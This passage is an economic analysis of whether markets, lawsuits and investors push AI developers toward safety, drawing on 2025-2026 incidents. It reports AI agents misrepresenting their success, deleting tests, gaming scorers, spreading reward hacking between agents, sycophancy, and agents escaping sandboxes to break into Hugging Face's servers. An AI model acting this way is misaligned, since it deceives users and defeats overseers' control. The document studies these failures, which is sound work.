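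A lower rate is not always better for the customer, because a model can achieve it by declining too often. The September results for two models with the same overall score of 53 make the trade-off clear. For every 100 questions, they work out roughly as follows:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 42 |

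GPT-6 Astra gave 13 more right answers than Argon and 11 more wrong ones. It was the better choice for someone settling a bet, but someone checking a medicine dose would be better off with Argon, because a wrong answer would do far more harm than a right one would do good. Customers therefore have good reasons to disagree about how much a model should guess, and competition may give each of them a suitable product.

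That only works if customers can tell the products apart. A wrong answer looks like a right one until somebody checks it, whereas "I don't know" disappoints immediately. A customer who rarely checks will overestimate how useful the guessing model is.

Published rankings can correct for this, but the correction is small. In the current version of the index, accuracy counts for 10% of a model's overall score and not guessing for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. If GPT-6.2 Sol had cut its guessing rate from 55% to 15%, it would have gained two points, minus whatever it lost by giving up lucky guesses. Its whole improvement over its predecessor was also two points, so the incentive is not trivial. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models despite guessing on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

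The models had no tools in these tests. A product that searches the web before answering will probably make fewer such mistakes, so the rates are a better measure of how a model tends to answer on its own than of how often a ChatGPT user gets a wrong answer.

Both sets of measurements also bear on the question Ren and colleagues asked. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were equally capable by the index, yet one guessed more than three times as often as the other. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests but a very high guessing rate. Google's Gemini 4 models cheat more, but the two with published guessing rates guess much less. These are too few models to establish a correlation, but among the leading models neither fault seems to disappear as capability rises. How much a model cheats or guesses depends heavily on what its developer chose to train it to do.

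### The flattering GPT-4o update

Cheating and guessing can persist because customers don't notice them. By contrast, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, had a fault that many users liked.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why it thought its April update had made ChatGPT more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI trained each update with reinforcement learning, combining several reward signals. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but people also tend to prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

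Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh their impressions against the favourable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

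OpenAI completed the release on April 25. Users soon posted examples of the model praising bad ideas, and OpenAI found that the model was also validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Late on April 27 the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy and to treat behaviour like this as a reason to block future launches.

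Zuckerberg could point out that OpenAI withdrew the faulty update within days, without an order from a regulator. But the commercial signals had favoured releasing it. User ratings helped create the fault, and the trial with users helped get the update released. Public criticism stopped it, but the behaviour was so exaggerated that people shared it as a joke, and a milder version might well have stayed.

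Later events suggest the demand was real. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users complained that they missed the older model's warmth, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. The restored model was an ordinary version of GPT-4o, not the April update, and warmth is different from flattery. Even so, a developer that follows its customers' reactions closely has a reason to err toward agreeing with them.

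An AI agent can earn a user's thumbs-up with bad advice, because what people approve of in the moment can differ from what serves them over months. This differs from the market failures economists usually describe. The harm falls on the customer, so there is no externality, and the customer can see every word of the answer.

### Faults that customers do not see

Competition punishes faults only to the extent that customers notice them. The sales a developer loses to a fault are roughly

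f × p × L

where f is how often the fault occurs, p is the chance that the customer notices, and L is the business lost each time one does. Suppose an agent falsely reports success in 2% of sessions and customers notice half of these cases, so that 1% of sessions end in a complaint. The developer can halve the complaints by halving the false reports. It can also halve them by halving the chance that anyone notices, and its sales figures will look the same.

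If training rewards work that passes inspection, it can produce agents that do better work or agents whose bad work is harder to spot, and the second outcome can occur even if no manager chooses it.

Coding agents sometimes give users false reports about their work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for Transluce, a research organisation. In around 2% of sessions an agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in around 2% it evaded monitoring. Some agents merged code without permission or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format. It mentioned the deletion in its written reasoning, but its summary for the user said the conversion was complete.

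Users' own complaints look rather different. The project behind Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 incidents from public posts, and an AI model sorted them into overlapping categories:

| Kind of incident | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Doing more than the user asked | 1,566 | 43.4% |
| Destructive actions | 622 | 17.2% |
| Sycophancy | 328 | 9.1% |
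| Reward hacking | 217 | 6.0% |
| Tampering with tests | 45 | 1.2% |
| Hidden backdoors | 15 | 0.4% |

People mostly complain about obvious problems, such as unwanted changes and deleted files. Customers may be overlooking less noticeable faults, though those faults may also be rarer. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many sessions they came from.

Fixing the visible faults is still worthwhile, and it may help with the hidden ones. According to Faisal, Anthropic published research in August 2026 showing that models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. If that holds generally, customers who demand agents that don't cheat also get some protection against dangers they have never thought about. This is probably the best reply to someone who shares Zuckerberg's view. This argument depends on developers removing the cheating itself, not only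 the cases that their tests and customers catch.

An agent can also behave well when a customer tries it out and badly in another setting. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record of the team's work included a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the teammates who saw it cheated too.

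Having an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat gave little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. The cheating also carried over to new work. When agents were given a new problem and an empty record, 70% cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

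A company that tests one agent for a week and then deploys a few hundred could therefore get much more cheating than it saw in the trial. The company might eventually notice and complain, so the market argument still has some force, but it is weaker for rare situations that no trial covers and for harm to people outside the company.

Market discipline is weakest for the models developers use internally. Developers use their most capable models for their own research before selling them, and may never sell some of them. A developer may notice when such a model fails, but no outside customer can respond by leaving. Zuckerberg touched on this in his post when he urged companies to devote most of their computing power to serving people rather than racing towards AI that improves itself. By his own reasoning, a company that devoted most of its computing power to that race would have less to fear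 from its customers.

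## Reputation, lawsuits and customer reactions

Customers cannot punish a developer for what happens inside its laboratories, and they have little reason to punish it for harm to strangers. But a company with a bad safety record also has to deal with courts, regulators and investors.

Customers can act fastest, leaving within minutes, and sometimes they leave over conduct that never affected them. Courts and regulators are slower but can act for people who aren't customers. Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Investors can sell their shares or pay less for new ones, which makes it more expensive for the company to buy chips and to pay staff in stock. These possible losses all raise v in the keep-or-drop rule if the developer anticipates them. A good record could also raise v by attracting customers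 and cheaper capital.

Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that some people, including President Trump, point to civil or criminal liability as a reason to expect safe products. But Mills adds that Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and that the leading developers must outpace their competitors to earn a return on it. Investors may therefore punish a company for being slow as readily as for being unsafe.

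### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic gave up government business rather than lift its ban on the military using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The company had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that it permit any lawful use, and gave it until February 27 to agree. Anthropic refused. Trump then announced that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

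OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. By the end of the next day, Claude was the top free app in Apple's US store, ahead of ChatGPT. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks app use, estimated that US downloads of Claude rose 37% that Friday and another 51% on Saturday. It also estimated that Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often on Saturday as on Friday.

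People sometimes reward a company for a commitment that protects others, but the conditions in this case were unusual. The refusal was front-page news, anyone could understand it, and a close competitor made what looked like the opposite choice within hours. Few people will change apps because a company shortened a test or weakened a filter.

The downloads were also worth less than they appeared, because most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses and many app users pay nothing. In court papers filed in March, Anthropic's executives estimated that the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. They said two financial companies would not sign contracts worth a combined $80 million without the right to cancel at will. The executives were trying to convince a judge that the company was suffering serious harm, so they had reason to choose high estimates.

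Neither effect is visible in the company's accounts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17 billion in the third quarter alone, so revenue came in roughly twice as fast in the months after the dispute. Nobody can say how much it would have grown without the dispute. When growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed this mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its competitors', and mentioned the data-retention rule on its strongest model as another irritant. He did not mention the Pentagon in that explanation.

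In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals court panel upheld the supply-chain designation, according to Nolan, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Other developers have seen that a large customer can punish a company for keeping a safety commitment, and that the company may spend most of a year in court without a final ruling.

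### Grok's sexualised images

xAI had the opposite problem. In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that xAI's chatbot Grok would edit photographs of real people to show them in bikinis or transparent clothes, and would post the results publicly. xAI owned X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

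Governments reacted within days. On January 9, X restricted Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of images but also made it a paid feature. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the following weekend. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation on January 12, and California's attorney general opened one on January 14. X then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The European Commission opened an investigation on January 26.

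Public anger and the threat of fines pushed xAI to add a missing safeguard in about two weeks. This is good evidence that reputation and regulation can work, even on a company that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers later gave an F. It is hard to credit anything else, because xAI narrowed the feature only after the complaints and restricted it further as the investigations opened.

The financial cost is much harder to find, and there is no sign that the images hurt xAI's fundraising. On January 6, with the scandal already in the news, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, $5 billion more than its target. On January 12 Hegseth said the Pentagon would use Grok on its networks. SpaceX bought xAI in early February in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. These figures don't prove that investors were indifferent, because they had probably agreed to most of the January funding before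 the scandal broke, and Elon Musk controlled both parties to the February deal, so its price wasn't set on an open market.

xAI fixed the fault that people were angry about, but the episode did not obviously make the company more careful in general. Grok 4.7, a later model, cheated in about half of its runs in Gray Swan's tests.

### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, suffered much more. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbot had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship. Other families brought similar cases. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

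Character.AI added parental controls and in November 2025 stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with several families on undisclosed terms. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, subject to court approval. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats, and the company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of people under 18.

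The public record does not show how much the lawsuits, or any other single factor, contributed to the billion-dollar company's decline. The lawsuits must have cost it money, and the age limit must have driven away users. But its founders had left for Google before the first of these suits, larger companies were offering chatbots that could also play characters, and the service was expensive to run.

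The timing also makes the lawsuit a weaker deterrent. Google made its deal with Character.AI, reportedly worth $2.7 billion, in August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, so the founders and early investors had already received much of their reward. A manager who expects to sell before lawsuits arrive has less reason to fear them.

Other developers may still have learned from it. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after the parents of another teenager sued the company. Liability is also especially well suited to protecting young users, because parents know which product their child was using, the conversations survive as evidence, and a jury can understand what happened.

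### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. The state alleges that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*.

No one had bought the agents, so no customer could return them. If California wins, developers will have to count the harm their internal testing does to outsiders as a business cost. That would extend liability to the models that market discipline affects least.

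The case is too recent to show whether this will happen. A court has yet to decide what duty of care OpenAI owed, whether it met that duty, and what the state can recover. OpenAI also began tightening its rules in August, months before the suit, so the suit cannot have caused those changes. They may have come from fear of a lawsuit, embarrassment, or real alarm inside the company.

Customers did not visibly punish OpenAI for the break-in. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter, which began in the month of the break-in. Some customers may have left OpenAI because of it, but OpenAI's new models seem to have had a larger effect on customers' choices.

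### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public in the United States must list the main risks to their business. The risk section of Anthropic's October 26, 2026 filing is 69,800 words long. Meta's equivalent section was 15,600 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

Lawyers write these sections partly to prevent lawsuits, because shareholders cannot easily claim that a company misled them about a danger it described. So the section covers almost anything that could go wrong, with little indication of how likely each problem is. It still shows which downsides of safety Anthropic considered important enough to disclose.

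One is delay. Anthropic told investors that it may postpone, restrict or never release a model if its evaluations or monitoring show a need for more testing. It warned that this could affect its competitive position and customer relationships, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). This is the r × d term of the keep-or-drop rule, stated as a risk to shareholders.

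Taking a position on safety can also carry political risk. Anthropic warned that its position on AI safety could bring scrutiny, backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The company also told investors that the Pentagon dispute could significantly harm its reputation however the litigation ends, as Nolan reports, and that customers might postpone purchases or ask for extra contractual protection. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) describes a wider warning that the government's actions and attitudes towards the company could reduce its revenue.

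Anthropic also said that a severe safety incident could bring liability, regulatory expense and a loss of customers' trust. The company conceded that people had already got round some of its safeguards, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). It also acknowledged that its models' capabilities could advance faster than it can develop and test safety measures for them.

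Anthropic already faces some legal costs. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, lists an investigative demand from the Federal Trade Commission, uncapped indemnities (promises to cover other parties' losses without a maximum), and a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that the company's insurance did not fully cover. Anthropic paid that settlement to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors could identify their books, and copyright law already set damages for each one copied, whereas someone exposed to a slightly higher risk of a pandemic has no comparable claim.

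The filing is weaker evidence about the commercial benefits of safety, because its risk section lists only dangers and would leave out those benefits even if they existed. Mowshowitz, who also read the rest of the filing, thinks Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as it could. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* called safety central to Anthropic's brand, but advised investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow its releases or limit how it makes money from its best models.

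Investors still bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares in November, and the price rose 17% on the first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. They were also buying fast-growing revenue and a leading model, so the price does not show whether the safety policies made the shares worth more or less.

Shareholders' influence over the company is limited in any case. According to the front of Anthropic's filing, a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake generally elects most of the directors, and a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Dissatisfied shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't vote to add or abolish a safety test.

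People outside the company have even less say. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing gives little space to the risks to everyone else, and proposes a second prospectus for the public. The gap follows from the document's purpose, since a harm to outsiders belongs in a share prospectus only to the extent that it might cost shareholders money.

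### Protecting the brand and preventing catastrophe

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, distinguishes between protecting a company's reputation and stopping its AI from doing serious damage. In Frazier and Adler's *Scaling Laws* (2025), a podcast interview, he says that people sometimes take AI safety to mean stopping a chatbot from using bad language. He thinks companies that do this are often practising "brand safety", which aims to maintain a good reputation and avoid offending customers or the government. Adler considers this a watered-down version of the problem that matters, which is preventing things like biological attacks and AI systems escaping human control.

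Adler's example of the difference is security. A foreign government that stole a frontier model could run it with whatever safeguards it liked. Adler said in September 2025 that none of the leading companies claimed to be able to stop a determined attempt by the Chinese government. His interviewer pointed out that developers have a commercial reason to protect such valuable property. But hundreds of researchers need access to the models, and strict security would slow their work and might let a less careful competitor get ahead. Adler thinks each company looks for security measures that won't endanger its lead. Customers can't tell how hard a model's weights are to steal.

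Harm is more likely to damage a company's reputation when it is visible, easy to trace and quick to appear. Grok's images met all three conditions because Grok posted them in public under its own name, and the victims recognised themselves within hours. If a terrorist used a chatbot to plan an attack over two years, investigators might never learn which model had helped, and the company could have replaced that model several times by the time of the attack.

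The size of the harm also matters. The table uses invented figures to compare an ordinary accident with a catastrophe for a company worth $1 trillion. It assumes that courts make the company pay for as much of the harm as it can.

| | Ordinary accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of happening | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm if it happens | $100 million | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm to the public | $10 million | $10 billion |
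| Most the company can lose | $100 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected loss to the company | $10 million | $1 billion |

The company has exactly the right incentive to prevent the ordinary accident. But it would pay at most $1 billion for a precaution against the catastrophe, even if that precaution were worth $10 billion to the public. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that working courts and solvent markets remain afterwards. If a disaster killed most people, there would be no customers to leave and no judge to award damages. The company's managers would still want to prevent it because they fear death, but competition would give them no additional reason to do so.

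### Near misses

Defenders of market discipline can reply that smaller failures usually come before catastrophes, and that customers, courts and investors can punish those failures. A developer that expects punishment for every near miss has a reason to fix the underlying weakness before it causes a disaster. California's suit is an attempt to create something like this incentive.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes letting courts add punitive damages for the larger risk a developer took when its AI system causes a limited harm that could easily have been much worse. Weil would drop the usual requirement of malice or recklessness in these cases.

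In the table, the company's expected loss falls $9 billion short of the expected harm to the public. If the carelessness behind the catastrophic risk also causes three smaller accidents on average, courts could close the gap by charging the company an extra $3 billion for each. But if there is only a 3 in 1,000 chance of a smaller accident, the extra charge would have to be $3 trillion, which the company doesn't have. The method works for dangers that produce many small accidents for every large one, but it would do little about an AI system that behaved well until nobody could stop it.

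Near misses must also become known before customers or investors can react to them. Anthropic disclosed in its share filing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, the model used a password it had found to get administrator access, then collected more credentials and looked at someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. Its share offering was still the largest on record, although some investors may have paid less because of the disclosure.

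Heavier penalties would make such events worse for developers, but also more tempting to hide. Aviation regulators faced the same problem. In the United States, a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, because the regulator values the information more than the fine.

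## Testing time and published test reports

Courts and investors learn about most of a model's dangers from the developer's own tests. Developers run many of these tests shortly before release and publish the results in a system card.

Some tests measure what a model could help a person do, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer system. In a human uplift trial, researchers give the same task to people with and without the model and compare how far they get. Other tests look for deception and similar misbehaviour, or check whether determined users can get round the safeguards. The developer's staff do most of this work, and outsiders repeat parts of it. The outsiders include METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Some outside testers get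 no access before release, some less than a week, and some more than 20 working days.

Testers need the final model or something close to it, so they can't start until the developer has nearly finished. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) describes these tests as on the "critical path", meaning that time spent on them delays the release. At the illustrative race intensity of $13 million a week, a six-month delay for testing would cost about $340 million, probably many times what the testers are paid.

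### From months to days

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in 2023. In April 2025, eight people who had tested OpenAI's models, some of them employees, told the Financial Times that they now had days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that some had less than a week and attributes the change to competition with Google, Meta and xAI. One tester called the change reckless.

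OpenAI agreed that testing had become shorter but disputed that it had become worse. It said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The evidence doesn't fully support some of the testers' complaints. City AM reports that researchers inside OpenAI thought the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. OpenAI did test o3, the model it was about to release, for these risks. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that o3 did not reach the company's "high" risk threshold for biological and chemical weapons, hacking or self-improvement. The complaint can only have been about how thorough the tests were, which the system card doesn't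 establish.

The comparison with GPT-4 may also overstate the cut. OpenAI released few major models in 2023 and many more in 2025, so each new one probably differed less from the last, and testers could reuse much of their earlier work. But one GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. A one-week test would have missed them unless automation had made the search about nine times faster.

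### Reports that came late or not at all

In 2025 several developers published system cards late or not at all, although the keep-or-drop rule suggests that cards should survive competition better than long tests do. A card takes little work to write once the tests are finished, and a release has to wait for it only if the developer has promised to publish both together.

| Model | Developer | Released | Safety report |
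|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25 | Six pages on April 16, a longer report in late June |
| Llama 4 | Meta | April | Brief |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 14 | No system card |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | None at release, a card in August |

Google called its March release "experimental" and said it had already run safety tests. It planned to collect users' feedback and publish a model card with the finished product. But within days it had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Critics told Fortune (2025) that the missing report broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate".

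Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the card that followed "meager", Fortune reported. The card's first version did not mention any outside testing. Google added a reference to external testers 12 days later but did not name them, according to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. In August, British lawmakers wrote to Google asking it to define clearly when a model counts as deployed, according to Fortune (2025). Without a clear definition, a company can postpone its report indefinitely by calling a public release experimental.

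OpenAI said it published no system card for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". This was a fair point about risk, since OpenAI's reasoning models beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks and one of them, o3, had a card. But according to AllSides (2025), GPT-4.1 also outperformed some of the company's existing models, particularly at programming. A promise to report on frontier models is weak if each developer decides which of its models count as frontier.

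xAI released Grok 4 without a card, which led to a dispute over whether it had tested the model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes such cards as an industry standard. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, complained that Google and OpenAI at least assessed their models before release and documented the findings, whereas xAI did not. Futurism reported that Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities. Neither was independent, and nobody else could tell which of them was right until xAI published its results.

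Cards probably slipped because they brought the developer little benefit. Few customers read them before choosing a chatbot, while journalists and rivals search them for faults. No US or British law required them at the time, although disclosure laws have since begun to change that.

### Testing in 2026

Outside testers were still losing time in July 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some had far less time to study a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with capped usage.

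Usage caps matter because dangerous behaviour can be rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

which is 39% for 5,000 runs and more than 99% for 50,000. A tester who reaches the cap after 5,000 runs will probably miss the problem, however skilled they are. Automation helps a great deal here, but only if the developer allows enough runs.

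Harder tests are also becoming expensive. Many models now score so highly on standard hacking tests that the results no longer distinguish them. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version based on serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading developer suggested letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

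More time would not solve every problem. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. A model that behaves well only when observed could pass a long test as easily as a short one. Chan also said that testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that METR, Apollo and the US government's testing centre lack the time and access needed for rigorous tests.

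Calendar time and automation are hard to compare from outside because testers report the days they were given, while developers describe their automated tests in general terms. The Future of Life Institute's grades give a rough idea of how developers differ in the testing they do and the information they publish.

| Developer | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ |
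| OpenAI | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D |
| Z.ai | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- |

Risk assessment covers tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing and rewards for people who report faults. Information sharing includes a company's record on incident reporting and regulation, so a thin system card may not be the only reason for a low grade. Still, the gap between the top three and the rest is wide. xAI now runs some tests for dangerous capabilities, but the institute found "gaping holes" in them, including a lack of data on whether its models can do AI research.

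OpenAI came out slightly ahead in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. That grade was based on evidence up to June 3. By then, agents in one of OpenAI's training runs had begun leaving messages for one another, which they were not supposed to be able to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on these tasks escaped their closed environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained some private data and many of the company's internal passwords and keys.

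Most of the agents responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, often after noting in their written reasoning that it was outside their task.

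The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They had already found a shortcut for producing the hidden strings. But their reasoning included the assumption that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they tried to find a way to fool it in files on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company, for this information, which could not have raised their scores because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

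OpenAI had several chances to stop this. By its own account, an agent left the first message during training on May 12, and another agent reached the internet on May 26. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its extent. They had the affected system rebuilt and let the tests resume. The attack on Hugging Face took place mostly between July 10 and 13. OpenAI found the agents through its security alerts only on July 19, after they had also taken control of one of its research clusters.

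### Harm before release

A longer test before release would not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI was not planning to release the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

Apollo gives several reasons why such tests are not enough. Some of the worst harm may happen while a company is using a model internally, for example if the model sabotages its successor. The danger also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. Testers who see only the finished model can't check any of this, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

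Competition gives companies more reason to use their best models internally first. An earlier paper by Apollo Research points out that a developer can use such a model to automate its own research, its scarcest resource, while hiding the model from rivals. It can outpace them for months without selling anything or publishing a system card. The Future of Life Institute's July recommendations to OpenAI included assessing the risks of internal use before broad internal use begins.

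The break-in also shows how unevenly a developer can apply its existing safeguards. OpenAI ran the test without the standing instructions, automatic reviews of the model's actions and other protections that ChatGPT customers get. It later found that ChatGPT's standing instructions and software reduced the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. OpenAI also wasn't running its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning on the test. It estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

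The absence of customers only partly explains these gaps. OpenAI reduced the safeguards partly to find out what the models could do without them. It was also already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, although customers see neither. But a fault in ChatGPT brings complaints within hours, whereas here nobody outside the company could complain until the agents attacked someone. OpenAI has since made the monitoring compulsory whenever it trains or tests tool-using models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also paused some training, accepting the delay.

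Apollo's remedy is to examine a model throughout training by testing intermediate versions, inspecting the training data and reviewing what the developer did when something went wrong. Its researchers worry that a fault visible halfway through training may be hidden by the end. Each time a test reveals bad behaviour, the developer retrains the model until the behaviour disappears, and enough rounds of this may teach the model to pass the tests without removing the fault.

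These checks can run alongside training, so they need not delay the release, and d in the keep-or-drop rule falls to about zero. A more intense race then gives the developer no extra reason to drop them. But v may also be close to zero. Apollo thinks developers already look for the faults that hurt their products and have little commercial reason to look for well-hidden ones. The checks also expose valuable secrets to outsiders, which raises c. Checks like these could therefore fail to spread even in a slow market.

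Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But it published the proposal on July 5, six days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers. The proposal was mainly about models that patiently conceal their aims. The agents at OpenAI were much less discreet, and the company still took over a week to find them.

### Better tests or just shorter ones?

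OpenAI's defence of its shorter tests is plausible up to a point. The time a test takes is roughly

T = S + W / k

where W is the work that machines can share, k is how many times faster automation gets through it, and S is the work that has to happen in sequence. An expert who sees a strange result has to think of an explanation, design a new test and run it before planning the next one. Suppose S is 2 weeks and W is 10. Without automation the test takes 12 weeks, and a twentyfold speed-up cuts it to two and a half with nothing lost. No amount of computing gets it below two weeks. If the same developer finishes in five days, it has left something out.

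Automation can also find faults people miss, as OpenAI's monitoring would have done in July. But someone has to think of a fault before automation can test for it. The flattering GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's automated tests because none of them measured flattery.

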